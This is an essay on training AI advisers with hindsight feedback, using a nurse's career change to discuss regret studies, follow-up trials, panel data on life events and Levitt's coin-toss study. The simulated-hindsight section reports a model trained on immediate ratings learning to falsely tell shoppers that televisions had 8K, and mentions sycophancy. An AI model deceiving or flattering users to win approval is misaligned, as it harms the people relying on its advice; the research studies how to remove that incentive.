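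*Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 people online. Three supported the original pattern with smaller effects, but the one that used people's own biggest regrets, as the Ithaca study had, did not. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016), only 54% of people named an inaction as their greatest lifetime regret, even though the regrets were on average about 22 years old.

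Researchers have also disagreed about what long-term regret feels like. Daniel Kahneman argued that regrets over inaction are mostly wistful and do not trouble people much. He and researchers who disagreed with him tested this together in three studies, and *Varieties of regret* reports that they reached "considerable common ground". A developer who counts regrets may therefore be grouping mild nostalgia with real distress.

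The proposed causes matter more for the nurse than the exact percentages. Richardson and Gilovich cite evidence that people romanticise the options they didn't choose, and that the worries that once held them back seem less serious later. Suppose the nurse had stayed on the ward because she could not afford to lose most of a year's pay. At 39, with the mortgage under control, she might think she had been timid. But the mortgage may be under control because she stayed. An adviser that learned from many regrets like this would start urging people to take such risks.

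### Good decisions and good results

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result depended on things nobody could have known, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Suppose one nurse visits three schools, saves a year's pay and accepts a secure post, but the school then closes. Another resigns in a temper and happens to find a wonderful head teacher. The first nurse made the better decision, but years later she may call it a mistake, while the second may call hers the best of her life.

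Outcome bias does less damage when an adviser learns from thousands of people, because the good and bad luck that distorts single verdicts tends to even out. If careful preparation works for 80 nurses in 100 and resigning in anger works for 50, advice to prepare carefully will get more favourable verdicts, even though 20 people blame it unfairly.

Averaging people's judgments still doesn't show how they would have fared had they chosen differently. Suppose 100 nurses retrain on an adviser's recommendation and 70 are content five years later, but 80 would have been content had they all stayed. If the contented nurses credit the advice, it gets a 70% approval rate even though it left ten fewer people content. All 70 may be answering honestly, since none of them knows how staying would have turned out.

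When people don't know how a rejected option would have turned out, they imagine it. Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret*, reports a finding by Feiler and Müller-Trede that people may feel less regret when they can see the rejected option's outcome than when it stays uncertain or unknown. Imagining the alternative may therefore make a choice look worse than it was. Growing to like a choice they can't reverse makes it look better, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

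### Harman's argument about later gladness

Even if the nurse remembered everything accurately and allowed for luck, her being glad at 39 might still not show that she chose well. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines the question in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). In steps, the reasoning that she criticises can be set out like this:

1. If I do this, I will later be glad that I did it.
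2. My later gladness will be reasonable, because I will not be confused or misinformed.
3. If I will reasonably be glad that I did something, then doing it is better than not doing it.
4. So I should do it.

People do things all the time because they expect to be glad of them later, and this reasoning often works. A nurse, for example, might make herself prepare for tomorrow's interview because she expects to be glad of it in the morning. Her goal is the same on both days, and the prediction only helps her resist watching television.

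Expecting to be glad about a choice does not show that it is right if the choice itself creates the reason for being glad. In one of Harman's cases, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, must decide whether to have his deafness treated. If they don't, he will grow into a person whose life has been shaped by deafness, and they will love him as he is. They will reasonably be glad that they did not change him. But the baby does not yet have that life or character, so their future gladness does not show that they should refuse the treatment.

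Many deaf people would dispute that treatment is the better choice, but the argument does not depend on this case. Philosophy Talk's *The Logic of Regret* (2015) describes a teenager who conceives a child on a whim. She can't regret it later, because raising the child becomes the most important part of her life, but the decision was still irrational when she made it.

In both cases the first two premises can be true, but the third fails. The parents and the teenager are glad because they became attached to someone after the decision. The nurse's case is milder but has the same structure. If she leaves to teach, she will become attached to her pupils and colleagues and be glad she left, but if she stays, she may be just as attached to the ward she runs and glad she stayed. The argument would then support both leaving and staying. She also can't decide by asking which life would make her gladder,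 because some choices create stronger attachments than others without being better.

*Can we intend the past*, a philosophical paper on affirmation and regret, argues that a person who affirms or regrets the past no longer views it as a matter of choice. On this account, when the nurse says at 39 that she would not trade her life, she is not answering the same question she faced at 34.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, however, Harman (2015) argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about the value of pregnancy and parenthood. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they think of how glad they are that their children exist. The same objection applies to the nurse's "yes", and a developer can partly address it by asking her a more specific question.

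### Questions that later judgement can answer

At 39 the nurse knows things that neither she nor a careers counsellor could have known when she was 34: how tired she is in her fourth year, whether her husband minded living on less, which of her fears came true, and what she has come to care about. The philosopher Dana Howard argues that expecting to regret a choice can rationally inform the decision, because it makes a person face how her values may change, but Howard does not think it shows that the choice is a mistake.

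The mistake would be to collect all this with a single question such as "Was it good advice?" Separate questions would keep the different meanings apart:

| What the developer wants to learn | What to ask the nurse | How to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| How life feels | How did yesterday go, from morning to night? | On ordinary days spread over the five years |
| How she remembers it | How have these years been overall? | At several dates, in good terms and bad ones |
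| Whether she chose wisely | What did you expect, what turned out differently, and could you have found out sooner? | With the original conversation in front of her |
| Whether she identifies with the result | Would you give up being a teacher for an easier life? | Separately from any question about the advice |

The question about expectations would work better if the assistant had asked her at 34 what she expected and kept the answer, so she didn't have to rely on memory. A counsellor who doesn't know how things turned out could also read the original conversation and judge whether the advice was sound. That would remove outcome bias from the judgement, but the counsellor couldn't learn anything from the outcome.

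Nurses who stayed should get the same questions as those who left. If the two groups were alike at the start and are equally glad of their choices, that gladness helps little in deciding which path to recommend, but their accounts of sleep, money and evenings may still differ.

The narrowest answers may be the most useful. If many nurses who retrained as teachers report that lesson planning filled their evenings until the third year, a developer can correct what the assistant tells the next nurse about a teacher's evenings without first deciding whether any of those career changes were right.

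## Collecting or simulating feedback after the advice

Careful questions about lesson planning only help if someone asks them after the nurse has started teaching. A developer can contact users again weeks or years after the conversation, or avoid the wait by simulating hindsight. Researchers have tried both, but they have followed up on life advice for only a few weeks and have mostly simulated hindsight about purchases and similar choices.

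### A follow-up after three weeks

The most direct evidence from real follow-up is a trial that Luettgau and colleagues ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in July 2025. They randomly assigned 2,302 participants to nine conditions, and each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight conditions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The model's instructions varied across these eight to cover every combination of three settings: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the participant's details and survey answers. In the control condition, people talked about a hobby.

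About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. Giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60% followed advice that a grading model classed as high or very high stakes.

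To measure wellbeing, the researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and work into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (−0.07 to 0.04), a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants whose model had their personal details scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those whose model did not, but no higher than the hobby group.

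These figures compare groups with each other, not with how people felt at the start. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conversations as giving a temporary lift, with wellbeing back to roughly its starting level by the follow-up. The early gap of 0.09 therefore need not mean that discussing a problem left people feeling worse than before.

The control group was essential for interpreting the answers. At follow-up, participants answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The difference was just as large in the control group, which had talked about hobbies, so it may only show that people who act on suggestions tend to feel better, or to say they do. Without a control group, a developer might have taken the difference as proof that the advice worked. The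 same caution applies to harm. Roughly 6 to 8% of participants in each condition developed clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rate was about the same in the hobby group.

The trial can't show whether talking to GPT-4o was better than talking to a friend or to nobody, because every participant talked to GPT-4o. Participants also reported for themselves whether they followed the advice, had only one conversation, and used a model with an extra filter that replaced harmful replies. The biggest limit for the nurse is the short follow-up. Three weeks after discussing a move into teaching, she might only have sent off for a prospectus. Good advice could lower her wellbeing for the first year, while she is short of money, and raise it afterwards. A developer who rewarded wellbeing at three weeks would then train the assistant not to give that advice.

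Measuring earlier and more often also has problems. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. After the first session, users of two personalised versions reported taking up less advice than users of a plain version, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. This appears to contradict the UK result, but one of the personalised versions had no information about its users yet, so its instructions may have caused the difference. By the last day, the gap had narrowed considerably.

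Ratings of the model's usefulness and competence rose over the five days in every group, while ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat. Some of the rise may have come from people getting used to the model. A developer who compares a first rating with a later one could mistake that effect for evidence that the advice had turned out well.

An adviser can also ask for feedback when something relevant happens, rather than on a fixed date. The browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues does this by watching for related emails. One participant in their study had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and then learned that the policy was no longer in force. For the nurse, a first payslip or a letter of resignation might be a better prompt than a fixed date. But the follow-ups in that study came after 44 hours on average, and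 69% of the captured conversations were about homework. To detect the nurse's resignation from her second school, the software would have to monitor her email for years.

### How many people a follow-up needs

Long follow-ups also need many people, because the average effect of advice is probably small. Suppose advice leads one person in 20 to make a move that raises their wellbeing by one standard deviation, which is a large benefit, and leaves the other 19 as they were. The average effect is then only 0.05 standard deviations.

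For a trial with two equal groups, a rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a difference of 0.05, n is 16 / 0.0025, or about 6,400 people per group. If half of them drop out before the final survey, the trial has to start with 12,800 per group, or 25,600 in all. A difference of 0.2 is four times as large, so detecting it takes one-sixteenth as many people, or 400 per group before allowing for dropout.

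Measuring everyone's wellbeing at the start reduces the number of people the trial needs, because researchers can then allow for some people being generally happier than others. The trial needs about 2,300 people per group if starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, and 4,800 if they correlate at 0.5. The correlation usually weakens over time, so starting measurements reduce the required sample less in a five-year study than in a three-week one.

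A bigger sample does not correct for who drops out. Suppose 100 nurses retrain and 60 are glad five years later. If 36 of the glad nurses answer the survey but only 14 of the other 40 do, 72% of the answers are favourable, although the true figure is 60%. Recruiting ten times as many nurses would give the same 72% with a narrower margin of error. Luettgau and colleagues kept almost everyone by raising pay from £12 an hour for the first session to £18 for the second, but keeping participants is much easier over three weeks than over five years.

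### Follow-up by survey

Developers cannot reasonably assign people at random to change careers. They could randomise the advice, as the UK trial did, but for many questions they will have to learn from people who made their own choices. One method is target trial emulation. Researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, what the two groups would do and when they would measure the outcome. They then look for people in existing data who behaved like each group, and weight them to make the groups as similar as the recorded information allows.

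Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used three waves of a US survey from June 2024 to January 2025. They compared adults who used generative AI at least several times a week with those who used it less. At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The 95% interval ran from −0.94 to 0.59, so the data gave no good evidence of a difference.

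In an earlier one-off survey of 20,847 adults, the same team had found that people who used AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression (*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, 2026). But a single survey can't show whether AI use made people depressed, whether depressed people turned to AI, or whether something else, such as a divorce, led to both. HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression* quotes the researchers as saying that such earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding", meaning that a third factor may explain them.

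The second result is better evidence about cause because the researchers measured AI use first and depression later, but it isn't strong evidence. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first wave (16.3%) came back, and if frequent users who became depressed were the least likely to return, the harm would not show up in the results. With that return rate, the trial in the sample-size example would need to start with about 39,000 people per group. The two studies also defined frequent use differently, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to.

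Both studies measured how often people used AI, not what it advised. A survey about career advice would also have to account for when people ask for it, which tends to be when something is going wrong. If the nurse opened the chat after a terrible week that no survey recorded, her recovery over the next month might look like a benefit of the advice.

Surveys can cover years of ordinary use, with many assistants and many kinds of people, which no 20-minute experiment can.

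### Simulating the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a way to get hindsight feedback without waiting for real outcomes. After the assistant gives its advice, a model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out. A person or another model rates the conversation only after this simulation.

The method depends on distinguishing two ways of valuing advice. Each measures expected benefit by averaging how good the possible results would be, weighted by their probabilities. The foresight value uses the user's own probabilities when the conversation ends, which an assistant can change just by talking. The hindsight value uses probabilities from a simulator, based on its own information about the world.

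In the main example, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Only the assistant can see the specifications. Buying a suitable television at the lowest price counts as +1, buying an unsuitable one as −1, and buying nothing as 0. Suppose the assistant falsely says that set A has 8K, and the shopper is 95% sure this is true. The probabilities are invented, but Liang and colleagues used this scale.

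- Foresight value of the lie: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90
- Foresight value of the truth: the shopper buys nothing, so 0
- Hindsight value of the lie: set A arrives without 8K, so −1
- Hindsight value of the truth: again 0

The lie scores 0.90 higher than the truth when feedback is given at the end of the chat, but one point lower when feedback is given after the simulated delivery. When Liang and colleagues trained a model on immediate feedback, it learned to claim that two of the TV sets had 8K. The model trained with simulated hindsight told the shopper that none did.

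This works only if what the assistant says may affect which television the shopper buys, but not what that television turns out to be like in the simulation. If the simulator's input included the conversation, it might treat the false claim as fact and describe a superb 8K picture, and the lie would get a high rating. When the simulator is a language model, a developer can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator then gives the assistant no incentive to distort the facts, since nothing the assistant says can change how the simulator models the world.

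In training, one large language model played the shopper, the simulator and the judge. Under immediate feedback, one assistant's satisfaction ratings reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true value to the shopper fell to −0.71. Under simulated hindsight, its ratings were only 0.41, but its true value was 0.18. The true value was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model ran the simulation, so a fairly crude simulator was good enough for this task.

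### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a set requirement. Half used an assistant trained in the standard way, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which was the measure of regret.

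| Measure | Standard training | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants got nearly the same immediate rating (first row), but one of them left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is a problem for anyone who relies on immediate approval. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the harmful assistant's rating fell by more than a point. The other assistant's rating hardly changed, so its users had not been giving it credit for false claims.

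The study gives good evidence that simulated hindsight can remove the reward for a lie that users would later discover. It is less useful for estimating how often deployed assistants tell such lies. The standard assistant was a small model trained on ratings from a simulated shopper who could not check its claims, and the participants read replies the models had written in advance. Each participant also shopped for an assigned requirement in one of only ten scenarios, and the purchases were hypothetical.

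Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. An assistant trained only on shopping scored 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up facts, up from 0.44 before this training. But its sycophancy, measured by how far its answers shift with the user's stated preferences, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667. This is discouraging for life advice, because a reply can flatter the nurse without containing a false statement.

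### From a television to a career

The simulation worked for televisions because the outcome followed from a specification sheet that the shopper couldn't see, so learning the outcome gave the judge new information. Liang and colleagues also tested restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, but they built these from the same kind of sheet. A course had features such as the instructor's background, the certificate and career support. The simulation did not include what happened to people who took the course.

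A similar sheet would help the nurse choose between two teaching courses, but not decide whether to teach, because nobody knows how she will feel in her fourth year. The simulator would have to guess, probably from the same kind of text that the assistant learned from, so its simulated hindsight would be another forecast. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, makes the related criticism that AI judges re-evaluate information the forecaster already had and can pass on their own biases.

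Under the independence rule, the simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't influence its errors. But training can still steer users towards whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose that 65 out of 100 nurses would be content if they stayed and 60 if they retrained, but the simulator predicts 75 for retraining because it learned from cheerful accounts by people who left nursing. Training would then favour replies that recommend retraining. If every nurse followed that advice, five fewer in 100 would end up content than if they had all stayed, even though the assistant never lied.

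The length of a career adds to the difficulty, because its value emerges over many years, while a buyer can see nearly all of a television's value on the day it arrives. Liang and colleagues prove that, as the simulated period gets longer, the judge's choices get arbitrarily close to those of a judge who can see the whole future. The proof assumes that later results count for less, and the gap closes more slowly when they count for nearly as much as earlier ones. If each year counts 5% less than the year before, the first five years hold only about 23% of the total value and the first ten about 40%.

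Errors also accumulate over a long simulation. If a simulator has a 90% chance of getting each year broadly right, and each year depends on the last, it has about a 35% chance of getting all ten years right. The definitions also assume that the user's preferences stay the same, which is doubtful for someone who changes profession. A developer could have the model play the nurse at 39 and give her opinion, but nobody could check that opinion either.

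Testing the simulator would require records of how real careers went after people received different advice, which is the evidence simulation was supposed to replace. Developers could test it on past careers, but the model's training data may already include those, and being right on average would not show that it was right about this nurse. Liang and colleagues say that a simple query may not capture complicated causes over long periods, and they leave more adaptive simulations to future work.

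Simulated hindsight could still improve the parts of career advice that follow from known facts. Reply A doesn't account for the nurse's loss of pay, so the simulation would show her unable to cover the mortgage in February. A judge who saw this would probably mark the reply down. The simulator needs only her salary, her savings and the length of the course to predict the shortfall, and a person can check the arithmetic.

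### Later work on feedback and simulators

Liang, who led the work on *RLHS*, has since moved towards real feedback. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks about unclear requests, acts, and then updates a written memory of the user's preferences if the user corrects it. If someone who used to like Coke now prefers Sprite, the agent brings Coke once, then updates its memory when corrected. The paper shows that an agent that never receives such corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely after a preference changes, while one that learns from them makes at most about one mistake per change, provided the request is clear.

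A guarantee of one mistake per change of preference is excellent for drinks, and for the household and shopping tasks used to test the agent. It would not reassure the nurse, because that one mistake might be choosing the wrong career. The guarantee also requires a user who can see immediately that the action was wrong and say what would have been right.

Other researchers are simulating longer periods, which makes the simulations harder to check. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses a simulator to develop advice on exercise. The researchers had data on 28 people, ran 100 simulations of each, and checked how often the real measurements for weeks 2 to 12 fell within the simulated range. They then ran the simulator over the 36 weeks of their planned study. They had no measurements for the later weeks, so they checked that the simulator's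 numbers stayed stable, which doesn't show whether it is right about someone exercising in week 30.

*E2SIM* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates everyday life, letting the consequences of earlier actions shape later ones. In a 60-day run, the system produced more storylines that an evaluator judged meaningful, and fewer near-duplicate actions, than four simpler methods. These are signs of a more coherent story, but they don't show that the simulation matches real life. For example, a simulated nurse who moves into teaching could have a varied and meaningful two months that don't resemble any real nurse's experience of that change.

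A simulator can also accurately predict something other than the outcome people care about. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation system on simulated user engagement. Over ten simulated rounds, the system earned more reward than the systems it was compared with, but the simulator calculated that reward. The paper calls the simulator a useful proxy, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". Even a perfect simulator of engagement would predict only whether the nurse came back to the assistant.

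Following up with real people could make simulators more trustworthy over short periods. *Future-as-Label* shows how to set up the test. A model is given only what was known on one date, makes a prediction, and is scored against what had happened by a later date. A developer could have a simulator predict what new teachers will say about their evenings after three months, ask the teachers when that time comes, and correct the simulator before using it to train an adviser. After a year of this, the developer would know how well the simulator predicts the first year of teaching, but its predictions about the tenth year would still be untested.

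## What long-running wellbeing studies show about major life choices

Nobody has tested a simulator's predictions about a teacher's tenth year, but researchers have followed real people for more than ten years. In a panel study, the same people answer the same questions every year, so researchers can see how each person felt before and after marrying, divorcing or losing a job. An AI adviser could use these records instead of waiting years for its own users to report back.

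The records don't settle the nurse's question, because people who change careers differ in other ways from those who stay. Even a sound estimate of the average effect might be a poor guide to her own case.

### How a panel study works

Every year since 1984, interviewers for the German Socio-Economic Panel have asked its members to rate their overall life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The average answer is about 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.55, so a change of one point is large.

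A one-off survey can easily mislead. Suppose Anna is married and rates her life 8, while Ben is single and rates his 6. Marriage seems to add two points, but if Anna also rated her life 8 when she was single, she gained nothing by marrying. *Reexamining adaptation and the set point model of happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) found that some of the difference existed before marriage in the German data. The 1,761 people who married during the study and stayed married were already 0.28 points more satisfied than the average panel member at least two years before the wedding.

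Researchers deal with this by comparing each person with themselves. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, did so with 20 years of answers from West Germany, about 130,000 in all. For unemployment, they used this regression:

LS_it = α_i + β′X_it + θ0·U0_it + θ1·U1_it + … + θ5·U5_it + ε_it

- LS_it is the life satisfaction of person i in year t.
- α_i is the person effect, a constant for each person. It covers everything about them that stays the same, such as a cheerful temperament.
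- X_it is a list of the person's other circumstances that year, including age, health, income and number of children, and β holds the weight given to each.
- U0_it is 1 if the person became unemployed within the past year and is still unemployed, and 0 otherwise. U1_it does the same for people who have been unemployed for one to two years, and so on up to U5_it, for five years or more.
- θ0 to θ5 are the effects on life satisfaction at each of those durations.
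- ε_it is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Researchers remove the person effect by subtracting each person's average from their yearly figures, so the estimates reflect only changes within each person's life. If people adapt to unemployment, the later θs shrink towards zero; otherwise, all six stay about equally negative.

A second regression replaces the U terms with "leads". Each lead is 1 if the person will become unemployed in a particular period (within the next year, in one to two years, and so on up to four years). Leads show whether satisfaction was already changing before the person became unemployed.

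### How quickly people adapt

Clark and colleagues ran the same analysis for six events. The table gives some of their estimates in points of life satisfaction, with men first and women second.

| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.39 | 0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | 0.21 / −0.05 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
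| Death of spouse | −0.14 / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Birth of a child | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
| Layoff | −0.16 / −0.14 | −0.25 / −0.14 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.00 |
| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |

Most of these effects fade. The gain in satisfaction from marriage and the loss from a layoff are both gone by the third year. Unemployment is the exception, at least for men, whose satisfaction is still about half a point lower after five years of unemployment. The figure for women at that stage rests on only 33 observations. These estimates compare unemployment with being outside the labour force. Compared with having a job, the first year of unemployment lowers men's satisfaction by about one point and women's by about 0.55.

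The figures for layoffs and unemployment differ because most people who lose a job find another, while the unemployment figures cover only those still out of work. Together, the two rows suggest that people recover from losing a job but not from staying unemployed.

"Full adaptation" is less certain than it sounds. Clark and colleagues use the term when they can no longer distinguish an effect from zero, which is more likely when few people had the experience. They observed only 123 men who lost a wife, and the 95% interval for these men in the third year runs from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of 0.1.

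The 2003 study found a much slower recovery. Lucas and colleagues estimated that satisfaction fell by 0.94 points in the first year of widowhood and then rose by about 0.1 a year. People came closest to their earlier level in the eighth year, when they were still 0.15 points below it. The same four researchers wrote both papers and used the same panel, so the difference between two years and eight must come from their choice of sample and model. An adviser who told a widow how long grief usually lasts would be relying on those choices.

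Results for divorce also vary. Clark and colleagues found that men's satisfaction fell steadily over the four years before a divorce but eventually rose above where it started, while Lucas, in a separate analysis of the same panel, found only partial recovery. The estimated effect depends heavily on the baseline. If a study started measuring in the last year of a failing marriage, when satisfaction had already been low for years, any later recovery would look like a benefit of the divorce.

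Marriage raises the opposite problem, because a couple who have lived together for three years may already have had much of the benefit before the wedding. Marriage itself would then seem to have no benefit. In *Do People Really Adapt to Marriage?*, Lucas and Clark (2005) responded to critics who raised this point about the earlier study.

Disability is the best-known example of adaptation, though the early evidence for it was weak. In 1978, psychologists compared lottery winners and people with spinal cord injuries with a control group. Lucas and colleagues point out that the injured people were substantially less happy than the controls, and that nobody had measured their happiness before the injury. Many readers still took the result as proof that people get used to anything. A later study followed people from the first week after a spinal injury. Happiness had overtaken negative emotions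 by the eighth week, but the study couldn't show whether people had returned to their earlier level.

In German data, Clark and colleagues found that people's satisfaction was 0.8 to 0.9 points lower in years when they reported major health problems than in their healthy years. That is about as large as the effect of unemployment on men, but the estimate doesn't show whether the loss shrinks over time.

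### The spread behind the average

An average effect of zero can mean that nobody changed, or that gains and losses cancelled out. Lucas and colleagues compared each person's satisfaction before marriage with their satisfaction two or more years after the wedding. The average change was −0.006 points, but the standard deviation was 0.98. If the changes follow a bell curve, about three people in ten ended up more than half a point happier, and about as many ended up more than half a point less happy.

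Changes in satisfaction around the time of a wedding differ greatly from person to person. The researchers calculated that someone with average satisfaction whose change was one standard deviation above the mean would move from the 45th percentile of the panel to the 75th, while someone whose change was one standard deviation below it would drop to the 23rd. Some of this movement would have happened without a wedding, since satisfaction drifts for many reasons. But most people whose satisfaction rose sharply around the time of the wedding kept the gain, which suggests that marriage suited some people and not others.

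The spread makes it hard to train an adviser on life satisfaction. Marriage added an average of only 0.115 points over all the later years, or about 0.07 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a trial would need about 2,900 people per group to detect this effect, and it would still not show which people should marry. An adviser trained only on the average would learn that marriage hardly matters, although it matters a great deal to many of the people who ask.

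### Why people who leave differ from people who stay

Comparing people with themselves removes only the differences between people that stay constant. It doesn't explain why someone leaves a job in one year and not another. Suppose the nurse resigns soon after a harsh new manager arrives. Her satisfaction falls before she leaves and recovers afterwards, and the recovery appears in the regression as an effect of her resignation. If the manager would have moved on by the spring anyway, the nurse might have recovered just as well by staying.

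This matters less for widowhood, because people rarely choose when it happens. People often divorce or resign in response to how their lives are going, and they also tend to leave when they have somewhere better to go. A nurse who resigns with a teaching post waiting for her has different prospects from one who stays on the ward after being turned down three times.

The German results are therefore more informative about losing a job than about choosing to leave one. To find the effect of a voluntary change, researchers would need cases where something unrelated to people's circumstances determined who made it.

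### Levitt's coin toss

For *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", rated their happiness, and tossed a virtual coin. One side meant making the change and the other meant not making it. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later, and about 30% also named a friend or relative he could ask.

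People made 22,511 usable coin tosses, about 8,000 of them on questions that independent raters considered important. On those questions, 56% of the people who answered the two-month survey had done what the coin toss indicated, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Heads, which meant "make the change," raised the share who made an important change by about 11 percentage points.

That small push was enough for an estimate. Chance alone decided who got heads, so the two groups were alike at the start. If the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did, then:

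effect of the change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Among people who tossed a coin about quitting their job, getting heads raised the share who had quit six months later by 7 percentage points. Levitt's estimate implies that people who got heads were about 0.36 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the extra resignations caused this whole difference, the seven extra people who quit in every 100 gained 36 points of happiness between them, or about 5.2 points each. The table shows this estimate and the others most relevant to the nurse, with 95% ranges calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

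| Question | Coin tosses | Extra people who changed after heads, per 100 | Effect on happiness at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit my job | 2,186 | 7 | 5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) |
| Break up | 1,686 | 16 | 2.7 (0.2 to 5.2) |
| Go back to school | 1,203 | 13 | 0.0 (−2.5 to 2.5) |
| All important questions | 8,026 | 11 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) |

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If undecided people judged their options well, those who made a change because of the coin toss should have done about as well as those who held off because of it. At two months, the two groups showed no clear difference in happiness on the important questions, so the benefit of changing apparently took time to appear.

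The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Average happiness in this group was about 6.9 out of 10, so a person at the average could gain at most 3.1 points, not 5.2. The calculation also magnifies small errors. If getting heads cheered people up by 0.1 points for a reason other than quitting, such as relief at receiving permission, dividing by 0.07 would add 1.4 points to the apparent benefit of quitting.

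Levitt's volunteers were unusual too. Most came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, his popular economics brand, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were willing to use a coin toss to help them decide. The estimates apply only to those whose choices the toss influenced, not to people who had good reasons to stay and never visited the site.

Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, partly because the experiment ended before 3,655 people were due to receive theirs. To check for bias, he used the friends' reports, which showed that 86% of those who followed the coin answered the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who didn't. He calculates that this difference could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply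 if they had got heads, which would have been a more serious problem for the happiness results.

People may also have persuaded themselves that quitting was right, much as Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder of the prints they couldn't exchange. Friends rated the participants' happiness about the same as the participants did, which counts against this, but there were too few friends to repeat the coin-based estimate with their ratings. In a 2016 working paper, Levitt called his results "merely suggestive".

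His experiment remains unusually good evidence about chosen changes because chance partly determined who made them. It suggests that an adviser shouldn't treat staying put as the safe default for someone who is truly undecided. The question closest to the nurse's is about going back to school, and its range runs from a large loss to a large gain. After six months she would still be on her course, without a salary or a class of her own.

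### From averages to one person

Even a perfectly measured average can't show whether a particular person would gain from a choice, and individual outcomes have proved hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15. They could use thousands of survey answers from parents, teachers and the children themselves, collected between the children's birth and age nine. None of the entries was very accurate, and the best only modestly outperformed a simple model with four variables.

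Six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, therefore used the same study to predict 484, training up to 15,160 models for each. They measured accuracy with R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. Complex models beat a model with a single variable by a median of only 0.01.

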